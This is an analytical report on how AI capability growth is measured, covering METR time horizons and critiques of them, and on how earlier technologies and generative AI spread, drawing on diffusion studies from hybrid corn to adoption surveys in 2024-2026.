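Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. METR's formula assumes that a task's difficulty for an AI rises by the same amount each time the task takes humans twice as long. Nguyen and Fithian instead used the record of which systems solved each task to estimate its difficulty, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take.

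The curve is close to METR's straight line over most of its range but almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI, a half-hour task in the collection is typically not much harder than a two-minute one. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. On all 12 measures tried, the new curve was better than METR's line at predicting results on tasks not used to fit it. It changed the estimated horizons most for systems between 2 and 15 minutes, moving some of them outside METR's error margins. The estimates for the strongest systems hardly changed.

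Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. When they ignored how long tasks take people and plotted each system's estimated ability, suitably rescaled, the result was nearly identical to METR's chart. METR may therefore be measuring general ability at software tasks quite well, even where its horizons are doubtful as actual lengths of time.

They also warn that the relation may not stay a straight line for tasks longer than about 30 hours, the longest in the current collection. If it turns flat again, horizons could rise sharply with little real improvement, and if it turns steep, they could stall while models keep getting better. In other fields, human time may not predict difficulty at all. METR found only a weak relation in video-understanding tasks, and Nguyen and Fithian suggest that robotics may need a different scale.

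The measured growth rate of AI capability also depends partly on the choice of threshold. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the longest task on which a model is at least as reliable as the people METR timed, who also fail more often on longer tasks. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months by METR's measure, using the same models and results over the same period. When a model is nearly as reliable as people, a small gain in reliability can lengthen this horizon a lot.

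### How good are the human times?

METR could not get valid human times for 29% of the 228 tasks, and the gaps are worst among the long tasks, which matter most for recent models. As of January 2026, METR had timed people on only five of the collection's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a late-November post on the forum LessWrong, examined how errors in these times affect the results. METR treats each task's length as exactly known and ignores people who tried and failed. Including failed attempts increases the estimated task lengths and raises the models' horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's volunteers were, as a group, faster or slower than typical professionals by as much as individuals differ from each other, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3.

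The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because multiplying all horizons by the same number moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope. At the November rate, even a 2.3-fold error in the horizons equals only about four months of progress.

An error in the recorded task times would change the slope of the trend if it grew with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR introduced such an error by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. If METR did, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and time horizons would have grown faster than METR reports.

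The collection can also run out of tasks that models fail. Although a time horizon has no maximum, it will seem to level off once models solve nearly every task, unless somebody writes harder ones. In April 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that METR's chart might soon be obsolete for this kind of reason. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

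### A forecast by extrapolation

A January 2026 forecast by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, is a rare test of trend extrapolation on AI. The longest measured horizon was then about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra's middle estimate was higher, at 24 hours, because growth had recently looked faster. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

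Opus 4.6 reached a time horizon of about 12 hours within weeks. Cotra did not take that figure literally, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. But in March Cotra called the forecast much too conservative and guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. One reason was that Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours.

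METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the January forecast and far below the March one. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a higher figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, about a working week, but that is still less than half of 100 hours. The simple trend appears to have done better than the revision.

METR changed the tasks, which makes the result harder to interpret. Cotra's March guess was about tasks like those in the old collection, and she doubted that anyone would be able to measure it. Models may well have passed 100 hours on tasks of that kind while reaching only 27 hours on the new ones. Cotra thought they had already passed 100 hours on some very precisely specified jobs, such as writing a compiler.

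Still, the episode shows a limit of Farmer and Lafond's method of forecasting from the latest value instead of the trend line. The method works when deviations from the trend last, as they mostly did for the costs of the 53 technologies, but deviations caused by measurement error do not last. The apparent jump to 12 hours in February may have been partly measurement error. Starting from five hours in November 2025, a doubling time of 131 days gives about 7.5 hours for February, which is well inside the interval for Opus 4.6.

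Cotra also doubts that the measure makes sense for very long tasks. One person has to debug a failing test from start to finish, but a team can divide a month-long project into pieces. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, and many large projects may be more like those problems than they seem. If so, an AI that could reliably do two-week tasks might complete projects of almost any size by splitting them up. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a project well requires understanding the whole, and dividing a six-month project might itself take two months.

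### Work that needs judgement

Most of the evidence for fast growth comes from programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Automatic checking also makes these tasks easy to train on, since reinforcement learning needs a very large number of scored attempts. Progress on them could therefore be faster than on work whose quality is a matter of opinion or takes months to become clear. Epoch AI gives this as a reason not to assume that the speed-up it found is general.

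METR's November update included some work of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one task, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff judged none of the tests useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments worse than people did. METR had earlier found that AI agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the whole piece of work instead of running an automatic check.

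AI can perform worse on some tasks and still improve at them just as fast. Kinniment and colleagues found that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, and METR has seen similar exponential trends in other fields, although horizons differ greatly between fields. If horizons for ordinary work were 33 times shorter but also doubled every 3.6 months, they would be about a year and a half behind.

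That 33-fold gap comes from *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026). Naam compared OpenAI's and Google's own figures for work inside the companies with METR-style horizons, which he derived from the models' scores on Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some of the gap may come from the 80% threshold. METR (2026) explains that its formula has too few parameters to fit the 80% horizon separately, so a model that gets better at very hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. Moss thinks METR's 80% horizons are wrong by about a factor of ten.

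Naam also finds that the gap is widening. Between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's trend predict. If that continued, the delay between benchmarks and ordinary work would grow beyond a year and a half. But four months of data from one company are too little to establish a growth rate, and no series for judgement-based work is yet as long as METR's for software.

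## How fast did earlier technologies spread?

Even when a technology improves quickly, people benefit only once they adopt it, and adoption has often taken decades. Economists began seriously studying how technologies spread in the 1950s, starting with American maize farmers.

### Hybrid corn

Hybrid corn, a cross between inbred lines, yields roughly 15% to 20% more than ordinary varieties. *Hybrid Corn* (Griliches, 1957) traced the share of corn land planted with hybrids each year in 31 US states and 132 smaller districts. In Iowa the share rose from 6% in 1935 to 90% in 1940. Parts of Alabama and Georgia did not reach 10% until after 1948.

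Griliches fitted a logistic curve to the spread of hybrid corn in each area and summarized it with three numbers: the year when hybrids reached 10% of the corn land, the speed of the spread after that, and the share of land at which it leveled off. He then looked for what made these numbers differ between areas.

The starting year depended mostly on seed companies. Breeders had to develop new hybrids for each locality, and companies went first where they expected to sell the most seed. That is why the business took off in the Midwestern Corn Belt, although the key research took place in Connecticut.

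Hybrid corn spread faster where farmers stood to gain more from it. A 20% improvement adds more bushels to a large harvest than to a small one, so hybrids were worth most where yields were already high and farms grew a lot of corn. Those two variables explained about two-thirds of the variation in speed between states, and an index of living standards added no significant explanatory power. Griliches (1960) admits in *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* that this does not quite settle whether living standards mattered, because poor farmers and poor corn land tended to be in the same places.

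Profit also helped to explain how far hybrid corn spread in each region. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids almost exclusively. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, the hybrid share had levelled off at 30% to 60%, because hybrids were profitable only on the better or irrigated land.

### Industrial equipment and household goods

Seed is cheap to try, but most industrial innovations require a firm to buy new equipment. Mansfield's *Technical Change and the Rate of Imitation* (1961) studied how twelve industrial innovations spread among firms in four industries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, lists these industries as coal, iron and steel, brewing, and railways. Mansfield also fitted logistic curves and tried to explain why some curves were steeper than others.

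Metcalfe's *Ed Mansfield and the Diffusion of Innovation* reports that it took five to ten years on average for half the firms in an industry to start using an important innovation. Profitability and the cost of the equipment accounted for about nine-tenths of the differences in speed. That estimate is based on only twelve cases, so the exact share deserves little weight, but the result agrees with Griliches's.

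Firms can also take years to switch completely to a technology after they start using it. In a later study of 30 American railways, Mansfield found that over 70% took more than eight years to replace their steam engines with diesels, and 10% took more than 14.

Bass took the same approach to shoppers. *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* reports that his model gave good predictions of the size and timing of the sales peak for the household goods he tested, though those sales had already happened. *Diffusion of New Products*, a later review, reports that the pattern has repeated for many products in many countries.

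### Do people copy each other or just differ?

Imitation can produce an S-curve, but so can differences in how much people stand to gain from adopting a technology, so the shape alone doesn't show which is the cause. Fink and colleagues list two further mechanisms, both based on competition between firms: an innovation may be worth less to a firm once its rivals have it, or a firm may gain an advantage by getting it first.

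Metcalfe points out that even if adoption follows a logistic process, the curve will not be logistic if the ceiling or the speed changes along the way. Many real adoption curves reach their steepest point before half of the eventual adopters have joined.

Knowing who adopted and how is more helpful. On the western plains, adoption levelled off at low levels, which is evidence that differences in how much farmers gained affected adoption. If farmers there had only lacked information, word of mouth should eventually have persuaded nearly all of them.

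The way farmers adopted hybrid corn also suggests that they were learning about it. Almost no farmer planted all his corn land with hybrids the first time. Most tried them on a small part of it, which would make little sense if they already knew what they would gain. Iowa farmers who first tried hybrids very late planted a larger share straight away, probably because they had seen how their neighbours' crops did.

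The link between profit and speed fits both explanations. A larger gain makes switching worthwhile for more people, but it is also easier to notice, so people need fewer trials to be convinced. Most plausibly, differences in profit explain why some innovations spread faster than others and why some regions adopt them faster, while learning explains why the people who would gain don't all switch at once.

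### Spread between countries

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) covers 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention and adopted newer technologies faster than older ones.

An adoption lag says when a technology arrived but not how much people went on to use it. Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, estimated both, using data such as the number of telephone lines relative to the size of the economy. They assumed that a technology follows the same basic curve everywhere, shifted sideways if it arrives late and downwards if people use it less. In simplified form:

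log of use = intensity + trend + k × ln(years since invention − adoption lag)

The last term rises steeply just after a technology arrives and then flattens. Fifty years after an invention, it grows by about k/10 a year in a country with a 40-year lag, but by only about k/40 in a country with a 10-year lag. We can therefore estimate roughly when the technology arrived from the bend in the curve, and how intensively it is used from the remaining difference in height. The full model also adjusts for income, since richer countries buy more of most things.

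Comin and Mestieri found that adoption lags shrank most in poor countries, so the gap in arrival times between rich and poor countries narrowed. But poor countries were further behind rich ones in how much they used the newer technologies in the data than in how much they used technologies invented 200 years ago.

Comin and Mestieri then put these trends into a model of economic growth. Average income in Western countries was 1.9 times that in the rest of the world in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In the model, technology diffusion accounts for about three-quarters of that increase. Slow arrival mattered more in the nineteenth century and low intensity in the twentieth. They do not try to explain why intensity diverged.

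Fink and colleagues recently repeated the exercise with newer digital and energy technologies. The averages hardly changed:

| Study | Technologies | Countries | Average adoption lag | Intensity in poorer countries, relative to richer ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comin and Hobijn | 15 | 166 | 45 years | – |
| Comin and Mestieri | 25 | 139 | 42 years | 47% |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 | 41 years | 53% |

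Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic (S-shaped) curve once the data include how much each adopter uses them. This makes sense because a household can connect to the electricity grid only once but can keep buying appliances for decades.

### Does diffusion keep speeding up?

New technologies clearly arrive faster than they used to. Comin (2016) notes that mobile phones and the internet reached rich and poor countries within very few years of each other. Fink and colleagues estimate that the average lag fell from 50 years for pre-1950 technologies to 15 years for post-2000 ones.

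Part of that fall is an artifact of the data, though, because the average doesn't yet include countries that will adopt the newer technologies late. No technology invented after 2000 can yet show a 50-year lag. Lags probably did fall, since they were already falling among much older technologies, but 15 years is likely too low.

The evidence of faster spread is weaker for heavy use than for first use. Fink and colleagues see signs that poorer countries are catching up in their use of post-2000 technologies, but the gap widened for older ones. A country can get its first mobile phones almost as early as the United States and still use them far less, so anyone claiming that diffusion keeps accelerating should specify whether they mean first use or heavy use.

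Household data from a single country avoid some of these problems. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* analyses a chart of technology adoption in American homes. Electricity took about four decades to go from 0% to 70% of homes, and the telephone took about six. Across the technologies that reached 70%, the fitted time to get there fell from around 40 years in 1900 to around 17 in 2000.

The time technologies took to reach 10% of homes did not fall, but they went from a small minority to a large majority of homes faster. A new technology may therefore spread no faster in its first few years than one did a century ago.

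The sample also favours fast technologies. Epoch AI left out any technology that had not reached 70% by 2005, when the data end, including the internet. A device introduced in 1990 therefore had only 15 years to qualify, compared with about a century for one introduced in 1900. Epoch AI says this does not substantially change its conclusions, but it must make recent adoption look somewhat faster than it was.

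### When should the clock start?

The measured speed also depends on the starting date. The table shows how long five technologies took to reach half of American households, or half of adults for smartphones. The years in which they reached half are approximate.

| Technology | Reached half | Years since invention | Years since first widely sold version or service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 1925 | 94 (Faraday's generator, 1831) | 43 (Edison's New York power station, 1882) |
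| Telephone | 1946 | 70 (Bell's patent, 1876) | 68 (first commercial exchange, 1878) |
| Computer | 2000 | 55 (ENIAC, 1945) | 23 (mass-market home computers, 1977) |
| Internet | 2001 | 32 (ARPANET, 1969) | 8 (Mosaic web browser, 1993) |
| Smartphone | 2013 | 19 (IBM Simon, 1994) | 6 (iPhone, 2007) |

Of the five technologies, electricity spread the slowest measured from its invention, but the telephone spread the slowest measured from when people could buy the service. The internet took 32 years by the first measure and eight by the second.

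Mixing the two kinds of date causes more trouble. The computer spread more slowly than electricity did after Edison's power station opened if we count from ENIAC, an early room-sized electronic computer, but almost twice as fast if we count from the first mass-market models. Someone can therefore make a new technology look unusually fast by counting from a popular product for that technology and from the invention for all the others.

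The newer technologies in the table generally spread faster by both measures, so the choice of date does not fully explain the speed-up. It does affect the size of the speed-up, because the smartphone spread about five times as fast as electricity by one measure and seven times as fast by the other.

Kohli, Lehmann and Pae (1999), in *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion*, found that household goods usually spent a long time between development and launch. The longer this period was, the lower the product's p in the Bass model and the longer its sales took to peak. Measuring a product's spread only from launch leaves out this early sign that it may be slow.

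### Existing devices and new networks

Electricity and the telephone spread slowly partly because companies had to run a wire to every home. They had to raise money for each new district and had little reason to hurry to places with few customers. Cars needed roads, petrol stations and repair shops. In such cases, supply can limit how fast a technology spreads even when plenty of people want it.

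A service that runs on devices people already own needs none of this. Another copy costs almost nothing, and a new user can start within minutes. The games app Pokémon Go and the social network Threads each seem to have reached 100 million users in under two months, although the Pokémon Go figure counts downloads rather than regular users. Software updates also spread quickly. Epoch AI reports that half of eligible iPhones moved from one version of Apple's operating system to the next in about five weeks, and 70% in about five months.

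These services spread quickly because phones and mobile networks, which took longer to spread, were already in place. The services can't reach people without them. Comparing an app with the telephone therefore gives better evidence of the value of existing infrastructure than of people becoming quicker to accept new things. It is fairer to compare chatbots with earlier apps and robots with earlier machines.

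Quick adoption can also be a weaker sign of lasting use. A family that paid to wire its house in 1920 was unlikely to give up electricity a month later, but people often abandon free apps.

### Forecasts made too early

Diffusion models describe completed histories well, but forecasting is much harder. Griliches estimated each ceiling by trying different values until the data formed a straight line on special graph paper, after most of the switch to hybrid corn had already happened.

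A logistic curve's growth rate falls in a straight line as the number of users rises, so forecasters can estimate the curve's ceiling by extending that line to zero. Early on, however, small measurement errors have huge effects on the estimate. For example, a technology with a true ceiling of 100 million users might grow 66.5% a year at 5 million users and 63% at 10 million. A forecaster who measures both rates exactly will get the ceiling right. The table shows what happens if the second measurement is off by three percentage points. It also shows the effect of the same error after the halfway mark, when growth falls from 35% at 50 million users to 28% at 60 million.

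| Users when growth was measured | Estimated ceiling if the second rate is 3 points too low | Estimated ceiling if it is 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 million | 56 million | 670 million |
| 50 and 60 million | 85 million | 138 million |

Before the turning point, the same small error can almost halve the forecast or multiply it nearly sevenfold.

Better measurement would not help if the ceiling moved, as it did for hybrid corn. In 1960 Griliches expected hybrids to level off at 70% to 80% of corn land in the South, and he thought they had already leveled off at 30% to 60% in the western plains. American farmers now grow hybrids on practically all their corn land. Griliches had warned that better hybrids or a better market for corn could raise the ceilings. His forecasts for the plains were far too low, even though he had over twenty years of data and the curve there seemed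 to have flattened. A forecaster who fits a curve before the turning point faces the same risk with much less evidence.

Kohli and colleagues improved early forecasts by accounting for how long a product had been in development. The satellite television company DirecTV had not yet sold any subscriptions when it made a forecast with the Bass model in 1992, so it took its values for p and q from a survey of possible customers and the histories of similar services. *The Bass Model In Action* reports that the forecast compared well with what happened from 1994 to 1999. Companies have more reason to publicise forecasts that worked than ones that failed, so one success does not show how reliable the method is.

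## Is generative AI spreading faster than computers and the internet did?

Generative AI creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts. Most people first encountered it through ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. Researchers need to ask similar people the same question about each technology, at a similar time after its launch, to compare the spread of generative AI fairly with that of the personal computer or the internet.

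### A survey designed for the comparison

For *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming added questions about AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 per round. They defined generative AI and named some products, then asked workers whether they used it for their job. The wording was nearly the same as that of a question about computers that the Census Bureau began asking workers in 1984. A separate question covered use outside work.

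People who take online surveys might be keener on technology than others, so Bick and colleagues checked their results against other surveys. Another online panel had almost the same share of users. The Pew Research Center recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access. In February 2024 it found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT, compared with 29% in Bick and colleagues' survey later that year.

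The order of the questions affected the estimates more. The 2024 rounds initially found that 39.6% of adults used generative AI. The team later revised its 2024 results because it had changed the sequence of questions, according to the St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity*. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% for late 2024. It also reports that 27% of workers had used AI for their job in the previous week, 10% on every workday and 17% on some.

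The share of adults who use generative AI has kept rising. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) reported 54.6%, ten points more than a year earlier. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab tracks several surveys on its web page *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, where the latest figure is 62% for May 2026. At this pace, the revision of about five points equals six months of growth.

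### A faster start

Bick and colleagues measured each technology's spread from its first mass-market version. They used the release of the IBM PC in August 1981 for computers and the release of ChatGPT for generative AI. For the internet they used April 1995, when the US government retired its own network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They chose these dates partly by asking ChatGPT. The starting date can change such comparisons a lot, but an earlier date for computers, such as 1977, would only increase AI's lead.

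| Technology | Years since launch | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 | 20% |
| | 22 | 70% |
| Internet | 2 | 20% |
| | 7 | 60% |
| Generative AI | 1.75 | 45% |
| | 3.5 | 62% |

Generative AI reached about 60% of working-age adults in half the time the internet took to reach 60% of Americans. The early internet figures include children and pensioners, which probably exaggerates the gap a little, but not enough to reverse it.

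Most of AI's lead over the computer and the internet comes from its first two years. Adoption rose 45 percentage points in the 21 months after ChatGPT's launch and 17 in the next 21, or about 10 a year. The internet gained about 8 points a year between its second and seventh years, and the computer fewer than 3 a year between its third and twenty-second. The comparison slightly understates AI's relative speed, since growth usually slows once half the population has adopted a technology. Still, anyone who expects AI to keep spreading several times faster than the internet did is extrapolating from an early growth rate that has since fallen.

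Generative AI's early lead over computers was also much larger outside work than at work. In the original 2024 figures, 27% of workers used generative AI for their job two years after its launch, while 25% used computers three years after theirs. Outside work, 34% of adults used AI and 5% used computers. The revised figures show a larger lead at work, with 33% of workers using AI in August 2024. That share reached 45% in May 2026.

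Bick and colleagues think cost explains much of the difference. Computers were expensive, and early internet users had to buy a modem and pay for a connection. ChatGPT was free to try and required no technical skill. Similar rates of use at work therefore do not imply similar benefits, because a firm that bought a computer in 1984 must have expected large benefits from it, while an employee can open a chatbot to save five minutes.

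Early users of generative AI resembled early users of computers in most respects. Workers with a degree were about twice as likely as others to use AI in 2024, and the same was true of computers in 1984. Younger workers also used both more than those over 50 did. But men used AI more than women, while women had used computers more, largely because so many secretaries were women.

### Why do firms seem so far behind?

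Official figures of AI use for American businesses are much lower than those for individuals. The Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that had was 3.7% in September 2023 and about 10% in late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). By December 2026 it was about a quarter, and above 60% among computing and publishing firms, according to *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). But *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Gallup, 2026) found that 53% of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in the third quarter of 2026, and 16% used it daily.

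Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a Federal Reserve note, compares surveys from the end of 2025 that differ even more:

| What the survey measured | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 41% |
| Workers employed at firms that use language models | 54% |
| Workers employed at firms that use any AI | 78% |

The estimates differ mainly because some surveys count firms and others count workers. If an economy had one firm of 1,000 people and 99 firms of ten, and only the large firm used AI, 1% of firms would use it but about half of workers would have an employer that did. In the United States, firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of all firms but employ 27% of workers. The largest 1% employ more than half, and large firms are the most likely to use AI.

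Survey wording also affects measured adoption. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which would exclude a bakery that wrote its advertisements with ChatGPT. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) shows that the measured share of firms using AI jumped from about 10% to 17% when the Bureau began asking about any business function in November 2025. Hardly any of that jump was real growth, so a chart that joins the old series to the new one makes adoption look faster than it was.

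Even the broader question may miss many firms that use AI. Europe's official survey lists eight specific kinds of AI, which probably reminds some managers of software they had forgotten. In that survey, the share of firms using AI for any purpose is about five times the share using it for production. Applying the European pattern to the American data gives an estimate of 34% for early 2025, twice what the new American question found at the end of that year.

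Some employees use AI without telling their employers, so managers can't report it. Early workplace surveys found a good deal of this hidden use. Allen doubts that it still explains much of the gap, because executives now report high rates of use themselves. Allen also thinks some executives may feel pressure to exaggerate.

Finally, people may use AI without noticing. According to the Stanford monitor, self-reports can miss AI built into other products, such as spell checkers and autocomplete. In Bick and colleagues' 2024 survey, a quarter of respondents had never heard of generative AI. They skipped the remaining questions, so they counted as non-users even if their software included it.

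The share of workers who use AI is the best figure for a comparison with computers, because the 1984 survey measured the share who used computers. Survey results differ on whether AI use at work is still rising. The Stanford monitor reports that one recent survey found a fall, while Gallup and Bick and colleagues both found it still rising towards 50%.

### How much do people use it?

In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) describe adoption as "widespread but shallow". They asked nearly 14,000 workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did, and which of those they used AI for. In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers used AI. But for most tasks, fewer than 20% of the people doing them used AI, and no task had a share above 70%.

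Rates of AI use were highest for work with documents and data. According to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), 61% of people who read documents for technical information used AI to do so. No one reported using it to drive a truck or collect specimens from patients. But the task explains only part of the variation, since people who do nearly the same work often differ in whether they use AI.

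Most people who use AI use it every week but not every day, and it takes up little working time. According to the Stanford monitor, nearly 90% of users use it weekly and about a quarter daily. Since 62% of adults use AI, that is roughly 55% of adults weekly and 16% daily. In late 2024, workers used AI for 1% to 7% of all working hours. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, found that 69% of firms used AI but that the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Carollo and colleagues conclude in the Federal Reserve's 2026 review that most American firms use AI "not very intensively or at all", though adoption is growing rapidly.

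It is less clear whether people who use AI are using it more often. In Gallup's surveys, the share of employees who use AI at all rose from 40% in 2025 to 53% in the third quarter of 2026, while the share who use it daily doubled from 8% to 16%. But in Bick and colleagues' survey, daily use at work grew by 32% in the year to November 2025, almost exactly as fast as use of any kind.

Token volumes reported by AI companies have risen much more steeply. In October 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reported that its token volume had grown 50-fold in about a year. ChatGPT's user base had grown at most about threefold, so Epoch AI estimates that tokens per user may have risen up to 20-fold. Google's monthly token volume grew about sevenfold in the year to May 2026, while the share of American adults using AI grew by about a fifth.

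These totals are a poor guide to how much the typical person uses AI. Models now write longer answers, and a single company that runs AI agents all day can generate more tokens than thousands of people asking for recipes. Surveys can miss this growth entirely because a programmer at that company counts as one user both before and after it starts running agents.

Companies also publish studies of what people use their chatbots for, but chat logs rarely include the user's occupation. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that more than 15% of the ChatGPT conversations in OpenAI's data were classified as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that officially include that task. A lawyer polishing a contract and a scientist revising a paper end up in the same category. Logs also leave out people who don't use the product.

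### Where is AI spreading?

Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, has published the most detailed map of AI use by country. Appel, McCrory and colleagues (2025), in *The Anthropic Economic Index report*, analysed a million conversations and calculated an index for each country:

index = share of Claude use / share of working-age population

A country with an index of 1 uses Claude exactly as much as its population would suggest.

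| Country | Index |
|---|---|
| Israel | 7.0 |
| Singapore | 4.6 |
| Australia | 4.1 |
| South Korea | 3.7 |
| Indonesia | 0.36 |
| India | 0.27 |
| Nigeria | 0.20 |

Use per working-age person was 35 times as high in Israel as in Nigeria, and it rose strongly with income across countries. The United States accounted for 21.6% of all use, three times the share of second-place India. Within the United States, Washington, DC, and Utah had the highest rates, ahead of California.

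Comin and Mestieri found a similar pattern in earlier technologies, but those took about 40 years on average to reach a country. Claude had users in more than 150 countries less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, so the adoption lag has almost disappeared in much of the world, but the gap in intensity of use remains. Countries also used Claude for different tasks. Programming made up over half of use in India but only about a third worldwide, and countries with more use per person had a wider mix of tasks.

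Claude is one of several AI products and attracts many programmers, so the geography of its use may not match that of AI as a whole. People in some countries with a low index may prefer another chatbot, but brand preference probably can't explain differences of 20- or 30-fold. The figures are from August 2025 only, so they can't show whether the gap is closing.

### Is there anything unusual about this?

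Even if every number so far is right, AI may not be spreading in a new way. People already had phones and laptops, the product was free, and occasional use doesn't mean people rely on it.

ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but so did Pokémon Go and Threads. Unlike a passing craze, ChatGPT kept growing. *The Inference Bottleneck* (2026) puts its weekly users at 900 million in February 2026.

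Most of those people pay nothing. Epoch AI's figures imply that 5.5% of ChatGPT users had a paid subscription in January 2024 and 4% in April 2025. In February 2026 there were 50 million subscribers, or 5.6% of weekly users. The paying share has stayed small, but the number of subscribers has grown about eightfold in two years. Idle curiosity is unlikely to explain that growth.

The evidence on reliance is more mixed and depends on what a study counts as adoption. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which uses internet browsing records, counts a household as an adopter once anyone in it has used ChatGPT, even if they later stopped, because they might have switched to another tool or to the phone app. Bick and colleagues ask whether people use AI now, and the high rate of weekly use among those who say yes suggests that it has become a habit for most of them, though their use is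 usually light.

The historian of technology Lee Vinsel goes further than most sceptics. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk he published in November, he calls the pattern of adoption so far totally normal and even boring. He draws on decades of research on how people take up new tools. Information about a technology spreads with a good deal of hype, which leads people to experiment. A few early adopters show others what is possible. The rest try it and keep using it only if it helps, because they trust their own experience more than the hype. Most people wait until a new tool is obviously useful. Vinsel does consider AI already proven for historical research.

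The survey evidence fits this account. Bick, Blandin and colleagues found that people who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks than newer users do, and that workers whose jobs suit AI are also more likely to use it at home. They suggest that learning to use AI takes some effort at first, but that people then find further uses more easily. Farmers learned about hybrid corn in much the same way.

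But Vinsel's argument is about the process of adoption, which can be ordinary even when it is unusually fast. His claim that most people take up new technologies slowly is hard to reconcile with 45% of working-age adults using generative AI within two years. His claim better describes the later stages of adoption, such as the move from occasional to daily use.

### Has anyone fitted a diffusion model?

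Researchers have fitted few diffusion models to AI, and hardly any to the number of people who use it. Roman and Bertolotti (2026), in *Toward a new AI winter?*, list the studies they found. One applied the Bass model to AI patents, another adapted a standard theory of diffusion to one American university, and a third used an epidemic model to study how AI and other digital technologies spread among 380,000 firms in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

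Roman and Bertolotti's own model starts from the logistic curve but lets the ceiling move:

growth of y = r × y × (1 − y/u)

Here y is the level of a technology, r its growth rate and u its ceiling. The ceiling rises whenever the combined level of related technologies exceeds y. Better chips, for example, could raise the ceiling for AI, and more AI would then raise the ceiling for robots. The model is a sensible way to represent a technology whose uses keep multiplying, but it is theoretical. Its y can stand for performance, production or demand, and nobody has used it to estimate how many people will adopt AI.

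*Artificial intelligence is creating a new global linguistic hierarchy* (Occhini, Tanaka-Ishii and colleagues, 2026) fitted S-curves to the spread of mobile phones, personal computers, electric vehicles and language AI. It used the Gompertz curve, on which growth starts to slow earlier than on the logistic curve. The older technologies started slowly, while language AI rose steeply from the start and then slowed. However, the study counted people as AI adopters if at least one ready-to-use model covered their language, whether or not they had used one. A single new model can add a hundred million adopters overnight by this measure, so the missing slow start is weak evidence about people's behaviour.

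Epoch AI used data from Ramp, a company that issues corporate payment cards. In the reweighted data, nearly 40% of businesses were paying for AI in 2025, and a simple S-curve implied that about 80% would be by 2028. Epoch AI acknowledges that Ramp's customers may be unusually early adopters, and its forecast is far above the Census Bureau's figure of a quarter at the end of 2026.

### Can we see a ceiling yet?

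The national survey allows a rough test of the Bass model, in which each remaining person's chance of adopting can only rise as others adopt. Suppose that adoption was zero when ChatGPT launched, 45% after 21 months and 62% after 42. If everyone were eventually going to use AI, that chance would have fallen from about 29% a year in the first period to 19% in the second. The model can therefore match the figures only if the share of adults who ever adopt AI is between 62% and 72%.

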